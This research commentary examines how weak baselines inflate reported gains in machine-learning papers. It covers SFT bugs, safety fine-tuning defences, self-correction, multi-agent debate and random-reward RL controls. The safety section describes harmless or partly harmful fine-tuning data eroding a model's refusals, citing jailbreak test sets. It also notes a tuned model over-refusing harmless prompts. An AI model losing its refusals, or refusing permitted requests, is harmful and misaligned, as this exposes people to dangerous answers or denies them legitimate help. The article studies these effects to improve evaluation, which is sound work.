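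Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on shifting both scores together, as in the example above. They expect this to matter only when a task is neither too easy nor too hard for the model. A toy experiment on very small networks gives their idea some support, but it remains a hypothesis. The benchmarks tested helpfulness and mathematics, so it is also unclear whether pairwise losses make models safer. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt a claim that one pairwise loss beats another by a point or two, unless both were tuned with a similar search.

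### A bug that affected only the baseline

Even careful tuning can't guarantee a fair comparison if the older method's software is faulty. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found such a fault behind several apparent advances in mathematical reasoning. The standard recipe first trains a model on worked solutions (SFT), then uses reinforcement learning (RL) to reward it for reaching correct answers. Several newer "mixed-policy" methods blend the two stages, and their inventors reported better results than the standard recipe.

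Many of those comparisons relied on SFT baselines trained with software that had two bugs. To save memory, training programs often split a batch of examples into smaller pieces, calculate how each piece should change the model, and add up the results before updating it. In DeepSpeed, a widely used library, a bug introduced in September 2024 passed on only the first piece's result when the program kept part of its work in the computer's main memory, so the model learned from only a fraction of each batch.

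The other bug was that the software averaged the error within each group of examples and then averaged the groups, without weighting them by their number of answer tokens. If one group has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each token in the short group counts nine times as much as each token in the long one, when all tokens should count equally.

The newer methods ran on a library that does not use DeepSpeed, so the more serious bug harmed only the baseline. Limozin and colleagues measured each bug's effect by fixing the bugs separately and together. The scores are averages over six benchmarks and three training runs.

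| Average score of the SFT baseline | Averaging bug present | Averaging bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed bug present | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 | 54.0 |

Fixing the DeepSpeed bug gained 5.1 points with the averaging bug present and 4.9 without it. The interaction is −0.2 points, so either ablation gives nearly the same estimate of how much each fix contributed. An independent implementation of SFT scored 53.8, which is good evidence that the repaired software works properly.

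One rival method, SRFT, owed part of its advantage to the settings used to train its SFT baseline. Its developers used a learning rate ten times lower than other papers did and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues repeated that baseline, it scored 48.3, compared with 53.8 under the more usual settings. They calculate that this cuts SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1. However, the SRFT paper reported 49.7 for the baseline, so its published lead was 6.2 points.

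With the RL stage added, the corrected standard recipe averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with the 53.2 reported for SRFT, the best published rival. With 50 RL steps instead of 500, the recipe still averaged 55.6. The DeepSpeed bug and the weak settings therefore seem to account for the reported advantage in mathematics, but SRFT stayed ahead on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9.

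The critics' own comparisons have weaknesses too. Their most striking result is a 22.2-point lead on Llama-3.1-8B, but the nearest rival's score came from a paper that used a different prompt template. The template probably explains little of the gap, because the two rivals tested with the same template scored even lower. Limozin and colleagues also re-ran two of the newer methods only once each, and one of them, LUFFY, averaged 46.3 instead of its published 50.1. Their 3.8-point lead on the main model avoids this problem because it is measured against the best published score.

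Limozin and colleagues could not confirm the exact SFT setup for two of the five rival methods. They also did not test whether a mixed-policy stage would help a model that had already gone through proper SFT. Their study concerns mathematics, but the affected libraries are general-purpose, and they warn that the bugs could have distorted results in other areas.

### Ordinary settings compared with safety defences

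Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. A company might train a model to follow its house style and find that the model now answers dangerous requests it used to decline. Researchers have proposed defences such as mixing safety examples into the training data. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the damage comes from poorly chosen training settings.

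They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a public set of about 14,400 harmless instructions and answers, and then gave it harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of 520. A response counted as unsafe if it contained none of the phrases from a list of typical refusals. With the original settings, 15.96% of responses were unsafe. A search over learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation (how many batches the program combines before each update) lowered that to 4.62%.

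This was about as good as mixing in safety examples, one of the special defences, which gave 4.81% on Dolly. On Alpaca, a larger set of instructions, that defence gave 9.81% and tuning gave 8.08%. If the defence had been compared only with the original settings, the safety examples would have appeared to produce a gain of 11 points on Dolly, when better settings achieve as much without them.

Not every defence lost its advantage. A more elaborate way of using safety examples, called A-GEM, lowered the rates to 0.58% on Dolly and 2.31% on Alpaca, although the model became less useful. Kim and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, which keeps an exponential moving average (EMA) of the model's parameters:

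new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current parameters

The average starts at the original model, so a larger η keeps the result closer to that model. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of EMA's improvement that tuning achieved without EMA.

| Model and training data | Original settings | Tuned settings | EMA | Share achieved by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
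| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.70% | 86% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% | 3.08% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.46% | 13.27% | 3.08% | 83% |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | 49.04% | 18.27% | 1.54% | 65% |

EMA improves Llama on Dolly by 13.3 points over the original settings but by 1.9 points over tuned settings, where it reduces unsafe responses from 24 to 14. If these are treated as two independent samples of 520 requests, the 95% interval for that difference is −0.4 to 4.2 points, so it could be noise. The 5-point improvement over tuned settings on Alpaca is too large to dismiss as noise, and on Phi-3 the improvement is still 17 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers can largely avoid the safety problem without special measures. That fairly describes Llama on Dolly, but a tuned Phi-3 still gave unsafe responses to nearly one in five harmful requests.

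Kim and colleagues also tuned EMA by varying η. On Dolly, an η of 0.01 left 10.19% of responses unsafe, 0.25 left 2.70% and 0.4 left none, but at 0.4 the model's usefulness score dropped from 4.46 to 3.29 out of 10. They chose 0.25 as the best compromise. They argue that EMA still takes less compute than a full search over training settings. That is a reasonable advantage to claim, but it is different from making a well-tuned model safer, and a developer who has already done the full search gets little from it.

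Tuning also lowered Llama's score on harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, from 80.5% to 74.8%, while EMA kept it at 80.0%. The tuned model may therefore seem safer partly because it is more willing to refuse anything suspicious. It still failed on 48.9% of WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, down from 57.5% before tuning.

In one case, the choice of training data mattered even more than the settings. Llama gave no unsafe responses after ordinary fine-tuning on about 15,000 examples from a third instruction set, ORCA, so a defence tested only on that set could not have shown any improvement in safety.

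A defence may also look better than its rivals because the common settings suit it. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a defence of the same name, which is unrelated to the ASFT loss. They subtract a model's parameters before safety training from those of the finished chat model, treat the difference as a safe direction, and penalize changes at right angles to it during fine-tuning. In their standard test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles, using data that contained 10% harmful examples. Afterwards, 17.6% of its responses to malicious instructions were harmful without a defence and 4.0% with AsFT. With SafeInstr and BEA, two rival defences that rely on added training data, the rates were 16.8% and 16.4%, so both appear almost useless.

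All of those scores come from one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵. When Yang and colleagues varied the rate, SafeInstr and BEA worked well only within a narrow range, and harmful responses rose rapidly outside it. AsFT worked across a wider range, which is an advantage because developers fine-tune models for many purposes and won't always choose a rate that suits the defence. But the standard test may have used a rate at which the competing methods perform below their best. Kim and colleagues give 5 × 10⁻⁵ as an example of a high learning rate, although they trained all of a model's parameters, while Yang and colleagues mostly trained a small added set, which can work at higher rates.

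A fairer comparison would test each defence at its own best learning rate and report those results alongside the ones at the common rate. It should include Safe LoRA, which came closest to AsFT in the standard test, at 5.6%, but was not in the learning-rate comparison.

### How common weak baselines are

Individual repeat experiments cannot show how often the problem occurs, because researchers tend to re-examine results they already doubt. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) gives a broader count. It used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on learning from networks, such as molecules or citation links. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a result another paper had already published for the same method.

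That count may overstate the problem, because it includes any paper with at least one weak result. If a paper reports ten results and each has an independent 10% chance of being weak, the chance that at least one is weak is 65%. On the worst dataset, 29.6% of individual results were weak. Ritzert also did not correct for multiple comparisons, and warns that the leaderboard may combine results from incompatible tests.

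But the gaps were often large. In 38.5% of the cases Ritzert measured, using the better published value would have closed at least half the distance between the method and the best known result. Weak results were less common on a group of datasets with a public, manually maintained leaderboard, perhaps because authors could easily find a good score there.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024) applied a stricter test to machine learning for differential equations, mainly those that describe fluids. They considered only papers claiming that a learned model outperformed a standard numerical method, and judged whether each comparison was fair, for instance whether it compared the two methods' speed at equal accuracy. They found weak baselines in 60 of 76 papers, or 79%.

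The rate of weak baselines in AI safety research could be higher or lower than either percentage. Both surveys cover fields with established methods whose performance an outsider can look up or calculate. Safety researchers often write new tests for new models, so a reader may have no earlier score to check a baseline against. Their baselines can also be weakened by a worse prompt or fewer attempts, which neither survey counted.

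A count of weak baselines also doesn't show how many of the claimed gains are false. All four original baselines in Kim and colleagues' comparison with EMA were weak, so a survey would count them alike. But against tuned baselines, EMA still gained 2 points in one case and 17 in another.

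## Repeat experiments that gave the baseline the same prompt and the same number of model calls

Tests of self-correction can easily weaken the baseline by giving it a worse prompt and fewer model calls. In these tests, a model answers a question, criticizes its answer and then writes a new one, and each step is another call with another prompt. The final answer may beat the first because the model found its own mistakes, because the later prompts contained information that the first one lacked, or because extra calls help almost any method.

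Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, checked several published gains against these explanations.

### A requirement that arrived one prompt late

Their clearest case is Self-Refine, a self-correction method that Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. One of its tests, CommonGen-Hard, requires the model to write coherent sentences that use all of 20 to 30 given concepts. In the Self-Refine paper, self-correction raised the score for how well the text covers the concepts from 44.0 to 67.0.

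The original first prompt didn't clearly say that every concept had to appear. The feedback step asked the model to identify missing concepts and add them, so only the self-correcting condition received the full task. Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt telling the model to include all the concepts, and ran both versions on GPT-3.5.

| Concept coverage | One answer (1 call) | Self-correction (7 calls) |
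|---|---|---|
| Original first prompt | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| First prompt that asks for every concept | 81.8 | 75.1 |

Adding the extra sentence raised the score by 28.8 points with a single call. Self-correction raised it by 8.1 points under the vague prompt but lowered it by 6.7 under the clear one, so its Shapley average is only 0.7. A developer who relied on the original result would have used seven calls and scored well below a single call with the clear prompt.

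Huang and colleagues suggest that a critique acts as an additional prompt, which can steer the model away from a response that already fit the original instructions. They recommend including the full task description in the first prompt and putting as much effort into that prompt as into the feedback prompts.

Their experiment covers one task and one model, without error bars, and they chose the task because it illustrated the problem, so it doesn't show that Self-Refine's gains elsewhere had the same cause. Re-running the original prompts gave a gain of 8.1 points instead of the published 23, so much of the gain had disappeared before they improved the prompt, perhaps because the model was different.

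### Loops that stop when the answer is right

In the published tests of two other self-correction methods, RCI and Reflexion, the program running the loop compared each answer with an oracle label (the true answer to the test question) and stopped as soon as the two matched. Only wrong answers were revised, so revision could raise the score but never lower it.

Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains with oracle labels, then removed the labels so that the model itself had to decide whether to keep its answer.

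| GPT-3.5, % correct | First answer | Two rounds with oracle labels | Two rounds without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |

Random guessing could produce most of the gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, and the loop allowed two revisions. If GPT-3.5 had replaced every rejected answer with a random guess among the options it had not yet tried, half of the wrong answers would have become right, and the score would have risen from 75.8% to 87.9%. The actual score with oracle labels was less than two points higher.

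Without the labels, GPT-3.5 often changed correct answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA tend to look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer can push it towards a wrong option. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer about three-quarters of the time. When it switched, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

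The evidence of harm is weaker for the stronger models. GPT-4-Turbo got 91.5% of GSM8K questions right at first and between 88.0% and 91.0% after one round of self-correction, depending on the wording of the feedback prompt. The test had 200 questions, so this is a loss of one to seven questions. These results are good evidence against a large benefit from self-correction, but they don't establish that GPT-4-Turbo got worse.

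### Debate against a simple vote

In debate, the critique comes from several copies of a model, called agents. Each agent answers the question, reads the others' answers and then answers again. This takes many model calls, so a single answer is a poor baseline. A matched-call comparison gives every condition the same number of calls. The baseline usually uses its extra calls for self-consistency, which means collecting independent answers and taking the most common one.

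Huang and colleagues ran a published debate method on GSM8K with three agents.

| Answers generated | Debate | Simple vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate did improve on a single answer, which was right 76.7% of the time. The original debate study, by Yilun Du and colleagues, compared three debaters with a vote over three answers, and debate still scores slightly higher in that comparison. But three debaters who each answer three times produce nine answers, and a vote over nine independent answers scored 5.2 points higher than the debate.

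Huang and colleagues used all 1,319 test questions. Treating the two conditions as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 7.9 points for the gap between them. The original study used only 100 questions, so the standard error would be about five points and a gap of this size would be very hard to detect.

Voting works because a model's mistakes are partly random. If each answer had an independent 76.7% chance of being right on every question, a majority of nine would be right about 96% of the time. The actual 88.2% is lower because some questions are consistently hard for the model, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share. Debate might fix such mistakes, since an agent can read a better argument and change its mind. These results give no sign that it did so often enough to beat a vote.

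*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested this more widely, with five agents, seven benchmarks and several arrangements for who reads whose answers. It compared debate with a vote over the answers the agents gave before any discussion.

| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Single agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

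The vote needs five answers and two rounds of debate need another ten, so debate uses three times as many. It still scores lower on average. For Qwen, the whole difference comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate arrangement 76%. Without that test, the averages are 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for debate. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two points without arithmetic. Overall, debate was no better than the vote despite the extra answers.

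Debate also beat voting in some of the extra experiments. When the agents were assigned different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate scored 84.2% on professional medicine and the vote scored 82.4%. With assigned roles, the vote still scored higher than debate on school mathematics.

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the lack of a gain. They represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and write p for the share of counts on the correct answer. In each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it reads.

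Suppose an agent has 3 counts for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so p = 0.6, and it reads five answers from agents with the same belief. On average, three of those answers will be correct. That brings the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves p at 0.6. If four answers happen to be correct, p rises to 0.7, and if only two are, it falls to 0.5. These movements cancel out on average:

E[ p after the round | beliefs before it ] = p before the round

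A quantity with this property is called a martingale. In this model, debate changes individual beliefs but doesn't make the average agent more likely to be right.

The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons behind them. People who expect debate to help usually expect good arguments to beat bad ones, and this assumption rules that out. The proof is therefore better as a description of what these agents seem to do than as a demonstration that debate cannot work. Choi and colleagues have some evidence for the description, since the average accuracy of individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round.

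Choi and colleagues also tested two changes meant to improve debate. When they froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, the average score for five-round debate rose from about 71% to 83%, well above the vote. This again requires an oracle label, and they present it only as an upper limit. The second change, which could work in practice, lets an agent keep its answer when most of the others agree with it. With two rounds, it averaged about 76%, still slightly below the vote.

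### A lead at ten calls that mostly disappears

The best apparent counterexample is *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025), which asked models to infer attributes of products sold online, such as the shape of a piece of jewellery, from a picture and a title. With ten GPT-4o calls each, a vote over ten answers scored 86.69%, and two agents debating for five rounds scored 87.91%.

That 1.2-point lead depends on how the debate score was calculated. The products fall into five groups, and a separate table lists each group's accuracy after two, three, four and five rounds. The debate score of 87.91% combines each group's best round, for instance the second for footwear and the third for household goods. Nobody could know in advance which round would be best for each group, and the vote's score involved no such selection.

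The same table lists 86.83% for all products after five rounds, but the group scores beside it average 87.2%. With either figure, the lead over the vote falls to half a point or less, which is at most about eight of the 1,610 products. The other ten-call arrangement, five agents for two rounds, scored 86.15%, below the vote.

In that table, two debating agents scored 87.42% after two rounds, which takes only four calls. That is 0.7 points above a ten-call vote, but it was the best of seven arrangements tested on the same products, and a difference that small could easily be noise. The test would be worth repeating on new products.

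Debate also uses more compute than the same number of fresh attempts, because its later calls have to process the earlier answers. Huang and Caragea acknowledge this but do not match the token counts. They found that going from one round to two raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 1.7 points and increased its response time from 3.7 to 8.0 seconds.

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had already argued for cost-controlled comparisons in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024). They found that on short programming problems, rerunning a model when its code failed the example tests could match more elaborate agents at lower cost. That baseline is fair only because a programmer would normally have the example tests. Retrying until the code passed the benchmark's hidden tests would mean using oracle labels.

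### Starting models that scored too low

A trained model often needs only one call, like its baseline, but a poor prompt or poor sampling settings can still lower the baseline's score.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers that used reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. They compared each paper's score for its starting model with scores from the model's developers or from standardized tests. In most of the papers, the starting model's score was far too low, and in several, the fully trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested. Likely causes included unsuitable sampling temperatures, low length limits and answers in a format the grader failed to read.

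One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, is best known for training on random rewards, but it also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual reward for correct answers. It reported that this raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 28.8 points from about 49%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested the same starting model and got 64.3%. Measured from that score, the gain is about 14 points.

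Another of the papers trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example. It reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6%, according to *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the analysis by Baobao Algorithm Notes. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting model at 51.7%, which reduces the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9.

These corrected gains are rough estimates because they subtract one laboratory's starting score from another's final score. If better prompts and answer extraction would also have raised the trained model's score, the true gain could be larger than estimated. Some of the developers' scores also came from prompts that included worked examples, which the trained models did not always get. Chandak and colleagues concede that this is not entirely fair, but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to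 the prompt. Their analysis gives good reason to distrust the published gains, but it doesn't establish how large the real ones are.

Settling that requires testing the starting and trained models in the same way, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did. They chose the best sampling settings for each model, used suitable prompt templates and allowed long answers. They also repeated the small tests ten times, because chance strongly affects the scores. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition test, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Changing only the temperature could move a model's score by up to 15 points.

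Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, independently re-tested some of the same trained models, averaging results over 32 answers per question. The three models in this table all started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| AIME 2024 | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
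|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7% | – |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

The two re-tests agree closely on Open-RS3, whose apparent gain almost vanishes. DeepScaleR still leads the starting model by eight points, and it led by the same margin on the following year's competition, so its training seems to have worked. Tu and colleagues got a slightly higher score than published for DAPO, another trained model, and mixed results for a model from Nvidia, which scored higher than published on some tests and lower on others.

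STILL-3 is harder to judge. Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement and emphasize that many gains fall within the starting model's spread from run to run. But an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. Considering only run-to-run variation, STILL-3's six-point lead on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, which would normally count as significant. Its 1.7-point lead on AIME 2025 is well within the noise. The training may have helped a little, or only on the older questions.

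Reinforcement learning did clearly better when it began from a base model, one not yet trained to follow instructions or imitate a stronger model's reasoning. A method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, and the 1.5B version from 51.7% to 73.5%, with the same test procedure before and after. These gains of 15 and 22 points are about the size of the corrected estimates for the two papers above. They make it unlikely that better testing would erase every gain, though they don't confirm those papers' methods. The developers' instruction-tuned versions scored higher, at 82.9% and 74.7%.

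### Whether better prompts or newer models rescue self-correction

Huang and colleagues' negative finding on self-correction drew the same kind of objection that they had raised against others. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argued that Huang and colleagues' prompt was unfair because they had asked the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues instead used a neutral request to verify the answer and set the temperature to zero, so that chance would play less part in whether the model changed its answer.

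| Average over the benchmarks | First answer | "Find problems" prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

The objection is right that most of the loss came from the leading prompt, and the neutral prompt removed it. But the remaining gains are about one percentage point or less. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.00%, or one more correct answer out of 1,221 questions.

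In the same paper, GPT-3.5 scored 75.92% on CommonSenseQA when the first prompt asked it to explain its reasoning. It also scored 75.92% when the first prompt left out that request and the model corrected its answer afterwards, reasoning before it gave a verdict. The correction step was therefore no more accurate than adding one instruction to the first prompt. Liu and colleagues accept that self-correction resembles ordinary prompting techniques. Their main comparison did not include a vote over the same number of calls. Such a vote would need a temperature above zero, because the answers would otherwise be nearly identical.

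They also report much larger gains for some Qwen 2.5 models, including an average rise from 73.7% to 85.4% for the 14-billion-parameter version. However, the starting scores look suspicious. On GSM8K, the 14B model's first answers scored 74.5%, while the 3B model's scored 85.2%. A larger model should not normally do so much worse at school mathematics. The 14B model may have given answers in a form that the grader could not read, which a second prompt would then have fixed. Choi and colleagues found a similar gap on GSM8K, where single answers from Qwen2.5-32B scored 75.7% and those from the 7B model scored 87.1%. Reading a sample of the rejected answers would show whether formatting was the cause.

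*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including several that reason at length before answering, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and a response passes only if the grader, GPT-4.1, judges that it meets them all. The model could revise its response over up to five turns.

| Responses that met every requirement | First turn | Fifth turn, no guidance | Fifth turn, told which items failed |
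|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |

Without guidance, these models gained about two points, and many others gained nothing or got slightly worse. But Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Claude Sonnet 4 also corrected itself effectively on AIME 2024, which is not part of the new benchmark. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the small gains may not hold for their successors.

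The last column shows that the models could act on a good critique. It provides little evidence about self-correction, because the feedback listed the items the grader had just marked as failed, which is a more detailed form of oracle label.

Lee and colleagues also tried showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist from the second turn onwards, without saying which items it had failed. Its pass rate rose from 29.5% to 70.7% in one turn and reached 75.8% by the fifth. They conclude that models can revise but have trouble identifying what needs fixing. A simpler explanation is that the model had now been shown the grading criteria. None of their main experiments put the checklist in the first prompt, the change that raised the CommonGen-Hard score from 53.0 to 81.8. If Gemini scored about 70% on its first attempt with the checklist, revision would explain little of the gain.

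### What carries over to safety critics and debate as oversight

A safety critic is a model that reviews its own or another model's answer and requests changes if the answer seems harmful. The CommonGen-Hard experiment applies almost directly to safety critics. Suppose the critic's prompt forbids giving drug doses to anonymous users and the first prompt never mentions doses. The critic will appear to make the system safer, even if adding one sentence to the first prompt would have worked as well. A fair test needs a baseline without the critic whose prompt includes the critic's rules from the start.

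Safety evaluations can also have an equivalent of oracle labels. If a program revises an answer until the benchmark's own grader rates it harmless, the final score is bound to look good. A deployed system would have to rely on a different and probably less accurate judge, so the test should also use a different judge to decide when to stop revising.

The size of the effects may not carry over to safety. Huang and colleagues expected self-correction to work better there, because models can often recognise an inappropriate response even though they struggle to find errors in their own reasoning. Failure on mathematics is therefore weak evidence that critics fail at safety, and experiments that test critics on safety are a better guide.

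A simple vote is also harder to arrange than it is for mathematics problems, because five replies to a distressed user will all be worded differently. A baseline with the same number of calls could instead generate several independent replies and have the critic choose the safest. If revision beats that baseline, the critic is doing more than selecting among replies.

Extra calls may even be a disadvantage for an agent that can take actions. If each call had an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful action that takes effect immediately, seven calls would have a 13% chance of producing at least one. In that case, the baseline should have as many opportunities as the method, both to do harm and to improve.

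Accuracy can also change because a model attempts more questions. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained to reason. The number left unanswered fell from 2,492 to 63, but accuracy on the questions both versions attempted barely changed, from 17.4% to 17.1%. Safety scores can improve for the opposite reason, because a model answers fewer prompts. The tuned Llama model refused more harmless prompts, so researchers should report such refusals alongside any reduction in harmful answers.

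HH-RLHF, in which a model judges which of two responses people preferred, is the closest to safety of the seven benchmarks in *Debate or Vote*. Llama's best debate scored 54.0% and the vote scored 49.7%. Debate did better, but guessing would score about 50%, so neither method was much use as a judge.

In proposals for overseeing AI, two capable models argue opposite sides of a question to inform a weaker judge, such as a person without the expertise to check the answer alone. The debate experiments above mostly used copies of the same model answering as equals, with no weaker judge. Voting's success on school mathematics doesn't show that debate would fail as oversight, because a vote among people who don't understand a question cannot supply the missing expertise.

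A matched comparison is still useful for testing debate. A judge who reads several rounds of argument between two experts has read far more than a judge who sees only an answer, and might decide better for that reason alone. A fairer baseline would give the same judge an equally long case from each side, written by the same experts without seeing each other's arguments. Any remaining advantage for debate would have to come from the experts responding to each other.

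## Experiments that replace the method with a dummy version

Giving the baseline the same number of model calls removes one unfair advantage, but a method and its baseline can still differ in many smaller ways that nobody thought to match. A dummy control accounts for most of these at once. Researchers keep the method's procedure, compute use and outward form, remove the ingredient that supposedly makes it work, and measure how much of the gain remains. Placebos serve the same purpose in drug trials. Patients who take a placebo get the same appointments, attention and time to recover as those who take the drug, so any further improvement in the treated group probably comes from the drug.

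A dummy arm splits the reported gain into two parts:

method − baseline = (dummy − baseline) + (method − dummy)

The dummy's gain over the baseline comes from the prompts and scaffolding around the method, and any further gain by the full method comes from the ingredient being tested. But unlike a placebo pill, which has no active substance, a dummy version of a training method still changes the model, sometimes in ways that raise its score.

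### Rewards decided by a coin flip

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, applied this test to reinforcement learning for mathematics. They kept the questions, algorithm and other settings the same and changed only the rule for giving rewards, which normally go to correct answers. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
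|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip, which contain no information about mathematics, produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards. The remaining 7.7 points have a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 13, counting only the chance variation from testing on 500 questions. A researcher who had invented the majority-answer rule and compared it only with the untrained model would have reported a 27-point gain, and readers would have credited the rule.

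Much of the improvement came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, though it could not run the code. Of those answers, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues also got the model to write code more often without training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", and the score rose to 64.4%.

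The same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model had no useful habit of this kind. Random rewards also failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. This matters because many papers on new reward rules had tested them mainly or only on Qwen models. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing across model families and including a spurious reward as a routine control.

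### A prompt made of placeholder text

Shao and colleagues also tried a dummy prompt. They put a paragraph of "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin designers use to fill a page, before each question. It was about as long as the detailed prompt Hochlehnert and colleagues had used in their re-tests.

| Prompt for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | Answers the grader could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
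| The words "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Meaningless text of similar length scored higher than Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt (last row), so that prompt's 12-point advantage over the default may not be the effect of clearer instructions. With the meaningless text, the untrained model also came within two points of the model trained on coin flips, though the two used different prompts.

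Readable answers explain only part of this, since the placeholder prompt produced fewer of them than the detailed one. Shao and colleagues note that randomly picked prompts didn't always help, so the 68.8% may partly reflect a lucky choice. The result shows how sensitive this model is to its prompt, but it doesn't show that instructions are useless in general.

### Why random rewards raised the score

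The low starting score that Chandak and colleagues objected to also inflates the dummy's gain. Measured from Hochlehnert and colleagues' 64.3%, the gain from coin flips was only about 6.5 points. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced part of the low start to Qwen's official chat template, the fixed wording that marks who is speaking. The template sharply lowered the scores of base models that had not yet learned to use it, and much of the apparent gain from training was the model adapting to it.

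That leaves the question of how random rewards can push a model in any consistent direction. The algorithm, called GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares every reward r with the group's average:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 8 of 16 answers receive a reward, those 8 have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When a coin flip decides the rewards, each answer's advantage averages zero.

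But GRPO also limits how far one round of training can change each token's probability, here to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Shao and colleagues point out that this limit, known as clipping, limits chance increases for rare tokens but not for common ones. A token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 85% has a ceiling of 102%, which it can never reach. As a result, the model drifts towards what it already tended to do.

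With clipping turned off, random rewards no longer helped on average. However, two of the three ways of turning it off also cut the number of training updates to an eighth, which could by itself have kept the score flat. The third kept all the updates but gave erratic results, with some runs reaching high scores by chance.

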